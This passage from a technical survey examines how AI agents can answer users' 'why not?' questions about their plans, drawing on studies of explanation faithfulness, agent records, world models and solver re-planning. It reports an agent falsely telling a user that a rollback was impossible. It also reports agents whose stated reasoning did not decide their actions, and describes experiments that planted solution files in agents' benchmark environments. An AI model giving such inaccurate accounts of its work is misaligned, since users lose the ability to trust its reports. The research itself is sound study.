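Szeider notes that the ratings might accurately track some internal state that words can manipulate. Even so, the ratings are not reliable evidence about the task. Szeider did not test explanations of plans, but the same weakness could plausibly affect them. If a route tool is described as finding "optimal routes", an agent may tell the user that no better route exists, whatever the tool computes.

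### Where stated reasoning and action come apart

An agent's explanation can fail to follow from its reasoning, or its action can fail to follow from its stated conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two failures separately by having language models play poker. A player who faces a bet can fold, call (match the bet) or raise. As a reference for every decision, Wang used a simple rule that compares *equity*, the player's estimated share of the pot given the chance of winning, with *pot odds*, the share of the final pot that the player must pay in to call.

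The agents nearly always did what they had said they would do. When they had to state their decision on a marked line, the stated decision contradicted their action in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang also tried the common method of searching the agents' free text for phrases such as "should raise". This gave mismatch rates of 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite, but most of those mismatches were search errors. A sentence like "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the search picked the wrong one.

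The trouble lay earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion. Wang had Haiku write out its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision before each action. It departed from the reference in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Wang could classify 653 of these:

| Source of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The estimated equity was far off | 37.8% |
| The decision contradicted the rule the agent had just stated | 33.4% |
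| The case was close to the threshold | 28.8% |

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and wrote that it should raise if equity exceeded pot odds by more than 0.05. It then called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 218 decisions that contradicted the agent's own rule, 99.5% were too cautious. Instructing the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, they made up only 8% of the classifiable errors, so the problem varies a lot between models.

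If a user had asked Haiku "Why didn't you raise?", the reply "because the hand was marginal" would have accurately reported what it had written. But raising was better by Haiku's own numbers and rule. A user who asks "why not?" in such a case has found an improvement, and an agent that repeats its original reasoning will argue against it.

The study is also useful to evaluators. When an agent must put its verdict in a fixed field, the evaluator can compare that verdict directly with the outcome. An evaluator who has to extract the verdict from prose may end up measuring the extraction method instead of the agent's answers.

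### Predicting the agent and predicting the alternative

Simulatability tests compare an explanation with the model's later behaviour. Tests in poker also check whether the agent's decision follows from its stated reasons. Neither kind of test examines what would have happened if the agent had chosen an alternative.

The agent that copied the order of the customers in the request could honestly reply, "I followed the order of your list". That reply would let a reader predict all the agent's future routes, so it would have the highest possible simulatability gain. The reply that does answer a question about the route, "Starting at C would take the same 50 minutes", barely helps the reader predict what the agent will do with tomorrow's list. A gain of 37% is therefore not an accuracy rate for "why not?" answers, and there is no obvious way to convert it into one.

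Similarly, the evidence that models know something about themselves is a reason to ask the agent, rather than another model, what led to a choice. It gives the agent no advantage on questions about the world, such as how long a road is or what a rollback restores. A second model with the same information, or a map in the case of the road, is at least as well placed to answer those.

The tests are also much simpler than the situations in which users question plans. Most involve a single choice between two options. An alternative to a step in an agent's plan can lead to dozens of further steps, and an explanation has to get their combined result right.

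### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Two studies from 2026 trained models to give more faithful explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one version, they inserted a hint into a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. They rewarded the model for admitting that the hint had swayed it, and for not blaming the hint when it had made no difference. The training did not discourage the model from following hints.

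For hints, the simulator's score rose by 35 points. This score balances catching the hint's influence against raising false alarms. When the changed questions were ordinary variations on the original, such as the same question about a different substance, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Most "why not?" questions are probably closer to the ordinary variations, because a plan seldom depends on one planted sentence.

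The improvement also failed to carry over to hints against an answer. A person who asks why the agent did not choose B wants to know what counted against B, but a model that has learned to mention "the professor recommended A" may still leave out "someone warned me against B".

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models, each with 8 billion parameters. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. One question asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

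The researchers measured the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Training raised this correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on question types not included in the training. Training on random words transferred only weakly to phrases expressing a user's opinion, and only in one of the two models. The researchers could not explain the difference.

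Cheah and colleagues also tried training models only to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models became good at this, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still left those insertions out of their explanations. A model can evidently detect what changes its decisions without reporting it, so better introspection will not automatically produce better answers for users.

Both methods reward true statements about the model, but not about what an alternative would have led to, because that would require knowing the alternative's outcome during training. They may well make agents better at answering "What led you to start at A?", but there is little reason to expect them to help with "How long would it take to start at C?"

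### When a free-form answer is good enough

The answer to some "why not?" questions is already in the conversation. If the user asks "Why not serve B instead of A?" and the original request lists all three customers as compulsory, the agent only has to point to that line. The user can read it and, if the requirement was a mistake, change it.

A free-form answer is also enough when the calculation is short and the agent shows it. "C, B, A takes 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 50 minutes, the same as now" can be wrong, but a user with the driving times can check it in seconds. If the agent says only "C is too far out of the way", the user has no calculation to check.

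Low stakes can also justify relying on a free-form answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* accepts leaving both the reasoning and the judgement to a model in such cases, and in other cases recommends treating the model's explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. If an agent books one restaurant and gives a poor reason for rejecting another, the user loses little. When the stakes are higher, a poor reason can still give the user something to check. "It would break a prerequisite" was false about semester 3, but a student can look up the prerequisites in the course catalogue.

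If the user relies on a free-form answer, the question is worth wording carefully. A system can turn "Why not C first?" into a neutral request before the model sees it: "Compare the current route with the best route that starts at C. Show the times, then say whether the second is impossible, worse, equally good or better." This removes the suggestion that something must be wrong with C, and it asks the model for the times before its conclusion. None of the studies above measured how much this would help with plans, though Wang's result with the mechanical rule suggests that explicit instructions can reduce some errors.

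When the answer depends on the state of a database, the terms of a ticket or how a program will behave once changed, the agent has to look something up or run something, because rewording cannot supply a missing fact. A reply of "impossible" deserves extra suspicion. A user should expect the agent to name the rule or limit that prevents the action and show where it found it, which the Replit agent could not have done for its claim about rollbacks.

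## Answering from the record of what the agent considered

An agent that has planned the tour ABC usually leaves a record made up of its reasoning text, its tool calls and their results, and, in some systems, a log of each decision. When the user asks "Why not C first?", the agent can search this record for tours that start at C and report what it finds. For example, it might reply, "I calculated that CBA takes 50 minutes, the same as ABC, and kept ABC because I found it first." The user can check this reply against the line of the record it came from.

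This method mainly explains what led to the choice. It tells the user something about the foil only if the agent compared it with the choice at the time, and did so correctly.

### Looking up the foil

1. Search for anything that satisfies the foil constraint, whatever words the user chose. "C first" may appear as "CBA", as "start with the farthest customer" or as a call to a route planner with C at the head of the list. The search has to cover tool results too, because an agent can read about an option without ever writing about it.
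2. Classify the foil as never mentioned, mentioned and dropped, or tried and failed.
3. Quote the passage and say at which step it occurs.
4. Answer, claiming no more than the passage supports.

| What the record contains | Class | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No tour that starts at C | Never mentioned | "I did not consider starting at C." |
| "C is the farthest, leave it for last" | Mentioned and dropped | "I ruled it out at step 3 because C is the farthest customer. I did not work out the time." |
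| A route-planner call with C first, which returned an error | Tried and failed | "I tried it at step 4 and the planner returned an error, so I have no time for it." |

All three answers can be true, and none of them contains the correct verdict, which is that C first is equally good.

Wang's poker study showed that searching for set phrases is a poor way to do the second step. A model that reads the passage in context and has to quote it should do better.

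### What agents do with the options they don't take

The classes matter because an agent can only make up a reason for dropping an option it never thought about. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them. In SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, two sets of coding and command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars through typed commands, it was an extra command whose help text read "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw that text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

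The researchers then took the runs in which an agent had seen the solution and left it alone. Another language model read what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting and sorted the runs (figures in percent):

| Model | Tasks | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, no plan to use it | Preferred its own approach | Planned to use it, didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Terminal-Bench | 50.0 | 44.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
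| gpt-oss-120b | AppWorld | 78.3 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SWE-Bench | 96.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 75.7 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | AppWorld | 99.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | SWE-Bench | 98.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The judge also had a category for agents that suspected a trap, but it put no runs there. An agent asked afterwards might have told a user "I thought it might be a trap", and that answer would have been false in every run.

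The record often mentions an option without giving a reason for not choosing it. One agent listed "solution" among the available apps, then went straight on to look up phone contacts. It could truthfully answer only, "I saw it in the list and did not look into it." If an option appears only in a tool result, the agent can at least say when it saw it, which is more useful than "I did not consider it".

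Both models are well behind current ones, and gpt-oss-120b used the planted file more often when it reasoned for longer (37% of Terminal-Bench runs at the high reasoning setting, 11% at the low one). Newer agents probably overlook less, but I don't expect the silent cases to disappear.

Agents sometimes work out an option properly and then drop it, mostly when the prompt asks for several. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, gave small coding tasks to seven open-weight models and had a judge model that was not shown the prompt annotate 2,801 reasoning traces. The judge found no discarded approach in 1,934 of them. Telling the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one added about three discarded approaches per run.

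In one such run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed a counter that several threads could update safely. It considered sync.Map, a ready-made shared store in the Go language, but called it "a bit awkward for counters" and noted that it has no simple way to add one to a number. An agent asked "Why not sync.Map?" could quote that passage. However, the agents considered alternatives almost entirely in their reasoning text, and the number of code edits did not rise, so the record contains the agent's opinion of the discarded approach but no test of it.

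A builder who wants fuller records could put that instruction in every prompt. But it multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 and did not improve the success rate (95.2% with it, 96.5% without), so it is probably worth using only where users will question the plan.

For many choices, the record contains no comparison of options, because the agent did what it usually does or copied what was already there. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had four coding agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, add a function to a small web service. Six details were left open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or a string, and the tests accepted either version. With no similar code to look at, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it, again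 in 359 of 360 runs.

Which code the agents followed depended on which files it was in. They wrote the less usual version in 96% of runs when three example files covered the same kind of object (tasks), but in only 4% when the three files covered a neighbouring kind (projects). With GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples of string IDs to different files changed the result from 0 of 15 runs to all 15.

The experiment suggests that an accurate answer to "Why not string IDs?" is "The other task functions return numbers, and I followed them," though any of these agents could also produce a reasonable engineering argument for numbers. Zhu and colleagues measured the agents' choices, not their deliberation, so the claim that the agents made no comparison is an inference. In 45 runs with Sonnet, the agent had both ID formats in view, and it discussed the conflict in 22 of them. In the rest, it can honestly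 say little more than "I have no record of comparing the two." The user can still act on that answer by writing a rule that names the preferred version and gives it priority over existing code, which worked in 59 of 60 runs.

### Explaining a long trace

Traces can be too long for a person to read, and sometimes too long for a model. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a trace into a structured report. The system splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, a language model marks which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by the agent's next action, and which ones the evidence so far supports, with a pointer to the supporting passage. Ordinary code throws out claims whose pointers don't lead to a suitable passage. It also flags mismatches, where the agent treated a requirement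 as settled without evidence, or had the evidence but did not act on it. A language model then writes the explanation from the report alone.

The researchers ran this on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of the traces, a human annotator built the same report by hand. The system's reports reproduced 82% of the annotator's entries on average, compared with 6% when the same model filled in the report in one go. The 6% probably looks worse than it is, because a single wrong label made an entry count as wrong. Human evaluators disagreed outright that the explanations were faithful to the trace in 46% of cases for the plain model and in none for the system.

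The system explains only what the agent did, and nobody asked it a "why not?" question. Its flag for unused evidence comes closest to answering one, because it could show that an agent read about a better option but didn't act on it.

### Agents that store their reasons

Some older agents store their options and reasons in a form that a program can search exactly. A belief-desire-intention agent, the kind Winikoff works with, stores a tree of goals whose branches are the ways to reach each goal. Each branch can have a condition. In the coffee example, the agent can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. For the kitchen, it can use its own card or a colleague's.

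Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent fetches its own card. The full explanation of that action has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- its own card was available
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's

When the user asks why the agent did not borrow the colleague's card, the program drops whatever applies equally to both cards. Ann's absence helps explain why the agent chose the kitchen, but the agent would have gone there with either card. That leaves only the two reasons about the agent's own card. Winikoff computed contrastive answers like this one for 1,000 randomly generated trees. As full explanations grew beyond ten parts, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length.

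Among 104 participants, those who got the shorter, contrastive explanations trusted the agents more than those who got full ones, but participants preferred the full explanations in two of six scenarios. In one of these, the answer explained why a robot had not flipped a pancake by throwing it, and Winikoff suspects that few readers had expected the robot to do so.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, also identify when the foil stopped being possible. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and the user asks why it did not get one from the fridge. Their program finds the rule that produced the order and the rule that would have sent the robot to the fridge, and compares their conditions. The fridge rule requires beer in the fridge, so the program searches the log backwards for the last event that made this condition false, and finds the robot's discovery that the fridge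 was empty.

Davies and Esfandiari point out that if both rules had been usable, the log might not show why the robot picked one over the other. Language-model agents usually have this problem, because few of their options have explicit conditions. A builder can make the reasons easier to look up by having the agent fill in a short form at each important decision, listing the options it weighed, why it dropped each one and where that reason came from. The answer still won't be exact, because in Winikoff's agents the stored conditions and preferences determine the choice, whereas the form is only the language model's account of its choice.

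### When the recorded reasoning did not decide the choice

The reasoning text may be missing. Weinberger and Hozez could not analyse Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning because its thinking blocks came back empty. For such a model, "never mentioned" means only that the option is absent from the visible part, and the answer should include that caveat.

The record may also contain reasoning that had no influence on the answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests for this by replacing the first step of an agent's reasoning about a question with one that contradicts it, then letting the agent continue from there. A second model compares the new answer with the old one. In 77% of 30 traces from an agent based on GPT-4o, the answer stayed practically the same. One agent was made to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming and still gave almost its original answer.

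Khanzadeh calls this "Reasoning Theater", but the evidence doesn't support so strong a term. The agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it, which is a reasonable response to a false premise. On mathematical questions, where later steps depend more on earlier ones, the answer stayed the same after the change in only 20% of cases. The sample is also small and the model old, although the paper describes a set of 500 questions.

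The same test could be useful for a rejected option. If the agent recorded "C is the farthest customer" as its reason for dropping C, an evaluator can change that line to "C is the nearest customer" and have the agent decide again several times. If it keeps dropping C without mentioning the change, the recorded reason probably wasn't what led it to drop C.

### When the recorded reason is false

Suppose the agent's reasoning contains the line "CBA: 20 + 10 + 10 + 15 = 55, longer than ABC". The 15 is the time for the road from B, but the van would be coming back from A. The answer "I rejected starting at C because it came out at 55 minutes" is then faithful to the agent's reasoning, but the total is wrong, and a user who relies on it will wrongly believe that starting at C adds five minutes.

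A failed attempt is stronger evidence against an option than a calculation, but it shows only that one attempt failed. The agent may have mistyped an argument, or the booking site may have been down for a minute. A recorded reason can also go out of date, as when a robot rules out a plan because the fridge is empty and someone then refills it.

The answer should therefore distinguish what the agent believed from what is true. "At step 3 I put C first at 55 minutes, from 20 + 10 + 10 + 15" lets the reader see the wrong leg. The agent has to recompute the route or run the alternative before it says "C first is five minutes slower," which hides that leg.

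## Having a model predict how the alternative would have gone

If the agent never tried the foil, its record contains no result to look up. Running the foil now may be slow or expensive, and sometimes it is too late, as when a user asks why the agent did not sell some shares yesterday. The agent can then use a world model to predict what would have happened. A language model can serve as one by reading the history so far and one action, then writing the result, such as the output of a command or the next web page. An answer built this way takes five steps:

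1. Go back to the decision the user is asking about and collect what the agent knew at that point, such as the files, the open page and earlier results.
2. Replace the action the agent chose with the first action of the foil.
3. Have the world model predict the result.
4. Show that result to the agent, let it choose its next action, and predict again, until the task ends.
5. Compare the predicted end state with the outcome of the original plan, and give the verdict.

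A free-form answer may also contain a prediction ("that would have broken the tests"), but usually only of the final outcome. With this method, the model writes one prediction per action, so a user can find the step that decides the verdict and check it.

### How errors add up

Each predicted result becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If a world model gets 90% of steps right and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting ten steps in a row right.

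| Accuracy per step | 3 steps all right | 10 steps all right | 30 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |

Real mistakes are not independent, because after one wrong prediction the model works from an incorrect state, which makes further mistakes more likely. But many mistakes don't change the verdict. If a world model predicts 12 minutes instead of 10 for the drive between B and C, it will still predict that starting at B is slower. The table therefore shows how quickly a predicted run stops resembling a real one, not how often the verdict is wrong.

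### One actor and fixed rules

World models do best where only the agent acts and the rules never change. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs in text environments. A 7-billion-parameter model predicted the next result exactly 99.9% of the time in a simulated household and 98.6% of the time in a simulated science lab. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples but no training, scored 77% and 73%. The trained model was less accurate on an online shop (79%) and on calls to a wide range of software tools (49%).

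The researchers also had agents carry out whole tasks inside the world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the success rate of agents working in the real environment from the start. This ratio averaged 96% for the household and 91% for the lab, but only 67% for the shop, where the world model had to generate search results. When the predicted run started from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

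An agent asked "Why not the cheaper one?" often has the real search page in its record, and it should start its prediction from that page.

Predictions also got worse when an agent behaved unlike the agents in the training data. In the lab, when the world model was trained only on GPT-4o's runs, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 49%. Training on runs from four agents raised it to 81%. This is a particular concern for "why not?" questions, because a foil is something the agent did not do, and perhaps something that agents like it rarely do.

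### When other people act too

Many agents work among people who make their own decisions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, published in October 2026, measures how this affects predictions, using the board game Diplomacy and the betting market Polymarket.

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. The rules fully determine the next board, so a game engine can work out what would have happened under orders that nobody gave. The researchers replayed more than 33,000 recorded games between people and kept the 99.7% that the engine reproduced exactly.

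The world model was given the current board and had to predict the next one. In one condition it was also given the agent's own orders but no other player's, as an agent would have before the round. In the other it was given all the players' orders. The researchers prompted GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna at low reasoning effort, and trained two small open models on 20,000 examples. The table gives the share of 1,000 test positions for which each model predicted the whole board correctly.

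| Predictor | Agent's orders only | All players' orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 20.8% | 65.1% |
| Simple rule: every order shown succeeds, all other units stay put | 7.7% | 51.1% |

GPT-6-Sol did no better than the simple rule when it saw only the agent's orders. More training data didn't solve the problem either. Trained on 320,000 examples, Qwen3-8B reached 93.8% when it saw all the orders, but only 24.4% when it saw just the agent's. The small model could learn the rules of the game almost perfectly, but it couldn't predict what the six other players were about to do.

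The researchers also had the models guess the other players' orders first. GPT-6-Sol guessed 21% of them correctly. DipNet, a program that learned to imitate human players from far more games, guessed 46%, but its guesses led to a fully correct board only 0.1% of the time in rounds where units move. Errors add up across players much as they do across steps, because one misplaced unit makes the whole board wrong.

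Predicting the whole board correctly is hard, so a score that gives credit for each correctly placed unit is much more lenient. On that score, GPT-6-Sol got 83 out of 100 when given only the agent's orders, just 1.5 points more than copying the old board unchanged. Over five rounds, it scored 87 on the last board when it received the true board before each prediction, and 54 when it had to build on its own predictions.

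#### Predicting the effect of a different order

The next test comes closest to a "why not?" question. The researchers changed one player's orders by having all the player's units stay put, giving a single unit a new order, or using random legal orders. Each model predicted the next board under both the original and the changed orders, and the researchers compared the difference between its two predictions with the true difference from the engine.

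Some of the changes made no difference to the board, for example because the new move failed too. In those cases, the correct answer to "Why not that order?" is that it would have led to the same position. The table shows how often the models predicted a different position anyway.

| Model | Agent's orders only | All players' orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 45.9% | 89.7% |
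| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 51.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 59.6% | 29.4% |

A model that sees only the agent's orders has to predict everyone else's, and it may predict different ones for the two boards. The difference it reports then comes partly from the agent's order and partly from arbitrary changes in the other players' orders. Showing the trained models all the orders removed much of this error.

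Surprisingly, the GPT-6 models got worse, partly because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. In 17 groups of repeated identical prompts, GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time in only 3 of them. It probably also had more chances to make mistakes because it had to work out the combined effect of many orders.

A builder can guard against this by running the world model several times on the original plan. If those predictions differ from one another as much as they differ from the prediction for the foil, the agent has no evidence that the foil would have changed anything.

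#### Plans that work only inside the model

The researchers then had an agent play ten rounds from each of 500 starting positions, and counted a game as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. DipNet chose the orders for the agent and its opponents. The agent succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played directly in the engine. It also played the same games inside each world model, and the engine then replayed its orders against opponents who could respond to the real board.

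| World model | What it saw | Success inside the model | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | Agent's orders only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' orders | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Agent's orders only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | All players' orders | 55.6% | 50.6% |

An agent that relied on GPT-6-Sol's predictions from its own orders would have expected to succeed about twice as often as it did. For example, the model may predict that the opponent will leave a city undefended, and the agent then plans its next five moves as if it had captured the city. If the real opponent defends the city, the later orders no longer fit the board, and the engine ignores any that are illegal.

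Choosing between several options makes the overestimate worse. In a further experiment, the agent drew up several sets of orders, and a world model that was given only the agent's orders picked the set with the best predicted result. The predicted gain grew with the number of sets, but the real gain stayed the same, because the model was picking the orders it overrated most. An agent that picks the best of many foil plans by predicted result will have the same problem.

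This bias probably favours the alternative. The agent knows everything that went wrong with its own plan, and compares that with a prediction in which other people are more cooperative than they would have been. A free-form answer tends to err the other way, by finding reasons to defend the plan. Combining the two methods won't necessarily cancel out their errors.

#### A market without an engine

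On Polymarket, people buy and sell shares whose price reflects the chance that some event will happen. The models had to predict whether a price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Knowing the other traders' orders raised GPT-6-Sol's accuracy from 48.5% to 54.6%, a smaller gain than in Diplomacy. The gain was probably smaller because most of the test cases began with a large order by the agent, which can move the price by itself.

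Because nobody can replay a market with one order changed, the researchers reversed the agent's orders and compared each model's predicted response with the average response to orders of similar relative size in the trading records. GPT-6-Sol predicted a price move in the expected direction 84% of the time, but its predicted moves were about three times too large. The trained Qwen models were better at predicting what actually happened (about 60% accuracy when they saw only the agent's orders). But they predicted a move in the expected direction only 52% of the time, often because they predicted little or no response to the reversal. A builder who picks a world model by its accuracy on recorded events could therefore choose the worse one for answering "why not?" questions.

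### Holding the circumstances fixed

In Diplomacy, players write their orders in secret and then reveal them, so a different order from the agent would not have changed the others' orders in that round. An agent asked afterwards "Why didn't you attack?" should therefore give the world model the other players' actual orders along with the attack. This works for only one round, because the other players would then have reacted to the attack, and their recorded orders no longer show what they would have done.

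A prediction of how past events would have gone if the agent had acted differently should keep the same starting conditions and change only the agent's action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that two predicted runs may each look plausible and still differ in hidden background factors. If they do, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the decision.

Suppose the van drove ABC, and the tour took 62 minutes instead of 50 because customer A kept it waiting for 12. The user asks whether starting at B would have been faster. A world model that doesn't account for the delay predicts 60 minutes for BCA. BCA looks two minutes faster only because the prediction omits the wait at A, which would have happened on that tour too.

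*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a simple correction, which its researchers tested on simulated physical systems, such as a boat in a hidden current. It starts from what really happened and adds the predicted difference between the two actions:

estimate for the foil = observed result + (prediction for the foil − prediction for the fact)

For the van, this gives 62 + (60 − 50) = 72 minutes, so starting at B would still have been 10 minutes slower. In four simulators, the corrected predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes, compared with 38–46% before the correction, without further training.

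The correction assumes that the disturbance would have had about the same effect under either action. If the van waited at A because the shop opens at minute 22, a van that arrived at minute 50 would not have waited. BCA would then have taken 60 minutes, and the user would have been right. The agent has to know why the van waited, which it can't work out from the total time alone.

The same researchers prove that more data of the usual kind doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose the records show that each of two roads is jammed on half the days when a van uses it, and that each van uses only one road a day. The roads may jam on the same days or on opposite days, and the records would look the same. If the van got stuck on one road yesterday, the other road was also jammed in the first case and clear in the second. No world model can learn which case is true from those records, however accurate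 its predictions. It needs further knowledge, such as a traffic report from yesterday.

Nobody seems to have tested the correction on language-model agents. It is easy to apply when the result is a number, such as a cost or a running time, but it is less clear what adding a difference to an error message would mean.

### Commands and experiments

Coding agents often work alone on a machine that follows fixed rules, which should make the results of their actions easier for a world model to predict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained models to predict results in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and phone apps. A language-model judge scored the predictions out of 100 by comparing them with real results. The team's largest model scored 68.5 for software engineering tools but only 37.8 for web search, where the right answer depends on constantly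 changing pages.

The team also checked predictions that an agent makes in its own reasoning. In command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found the steps where the agent had written down what it expected to happen and compared each prediction with the terminal's output. Training the model to predict results raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%.

In one task, an agent was setting up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting the list's address even though the agent had added a routing rule for it. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would apply the routing rule before checking the recipient, and it kept adjusting the routing until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before looking at the routing, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.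 If a user had asked "Why not just fix the routing?", the trained model could have answered correctly that this wouldn't work and given the right reason.

The 78.3% covers only actions the agent took, because only those produced a real result to compare with the prediction. It also leaves out every step where the agent wrote no prediction. Accuracy could be lower for rejected actions, since the agent may have rejected some because it didn't understand them well. Even at 78.3%, ten independent predictions would all be right only about 9% of the time. In these tasks the agent saw the real result after each step and could correct itself, which is impossible in a predicted run.

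A model can avoid a long chain by predicting a whole program's result in a single step. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) does this for machine-learning experiments, where a real run means training a model. It trains a 4-billion-parameter language model on about 497,000 logged runs. The model reads a program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, and predicts what the terminal will show, including any error and the program's score on validation data.

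The trained model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best model tested with prompting alone. It caught every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but did worst on programs that ran out of time. This weakness matters because the answer to a question like "Why not train a bigger model?" often depends on the running time. The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, and on three unfamiliar tasks the match rate fell to 53.3%.

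The predicted score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases, but predictions based on statistics from earlier runs on the same task were already that close in 55.2%. Two competent programs often differ by less than 5%, and predicting which is better is harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, giving them a checked analysis of the data. The models picked the better of two solutions 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent with that accuracy should not tell a user that the alternative "would have scored worse" without running it.

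### When to rely on a prediction, and how to word it

A prediction is most trustworthy when the agent is the only one acting, the rules are fixed, the alternative takes only one or two steps, and the world model starts from a full description of the real state. The question "Why not delete that file?" can meet all of these conditions if the agent knows which programs use the file. "Why not offer the supplier less?" doesn't meet the first condition, because the outcome also depends on how the supplier would have responded.

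Confidence levels can help sort the remaining cases. Ko and colleagues' model predicts whether a program will crash and with what kind of error, and gives a confidence level for each prediction. Its predictions matched the real runs more often when its confidence was higher. Their agent accepted confident predictions and ran most of the other programs for real, which saved 30% to 40% of the running time with about equally good results. It also ran every program whose predicted score was the best so far, however confident the prediction. The same rule makes sense for "why not?" questions. If the model predicts that the foil beats the plan, the agent should try the foil in a fork before saying so, because the model will also predict this when it overrates a foil.

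Even an imperfect prediction is useful when an action can't be undone or tried in a copy of the environment. Li and colleagues had shopping agents predict the outcome before they paid, and keep shopping if they predicted failure. Allowing up to four of these predictions raised the success rate of all seven agents, in most cases by less than ten percentage points.

Building the prediction into a fixed procedure is probably better than giving the agent a world model and letting it decide when to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents given such a tool hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulations.

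The answer has to make clear that nobody ran the alternative. It should also state where the prediction starts, how many steps it covers and what it assumes about other people. A coding agent might say, "I haven't tried this. Starting from the files as they were at step 12, I predict that the tests would fail at once, because the new library needs a later version of Python. You can check by running the first command." A trading agent might say, "If the other traders had done exactly what they did, selling at noon would have brought in about $40 more. I don't know how they would have reacted to the sale."

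A predicted error message is grounds for saying "I expect this to fail", but not for calling the action impossible. A track record helps the user decide how much to trust the prediction. An agent can easily build one by writing down what it expects before each action and counting how often it was right, although the count will cover only the actions it chose. To learn how well the agent predicts the others, a builder has to run some of the rejected actions as well.

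## Re-planning with a solver under the user's alternative

When a task has exact rules and costs, as route planning and timetabling do, the agent can have a solver look for the best plan that contains the foil instead of guessing how the alternative would have gone. The solver works on a domain model, a formal statement of the actions, constraints and costs. For the van, the domain model consists of the driving times and the rules of the tour, including the one about direct roads.

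The agent answers a "why not?" question in six steps:

1. Check the original plan against the domain model and compute its cost. If the plan breaks a constraint, there is a mistake in the plan or in the model, and the agent has to find it before going on.
2. Solve the problem without the foil. This gives the best possible cost, J*.
3. Write the foil as a constraint, and confirm that the original plan violates it.
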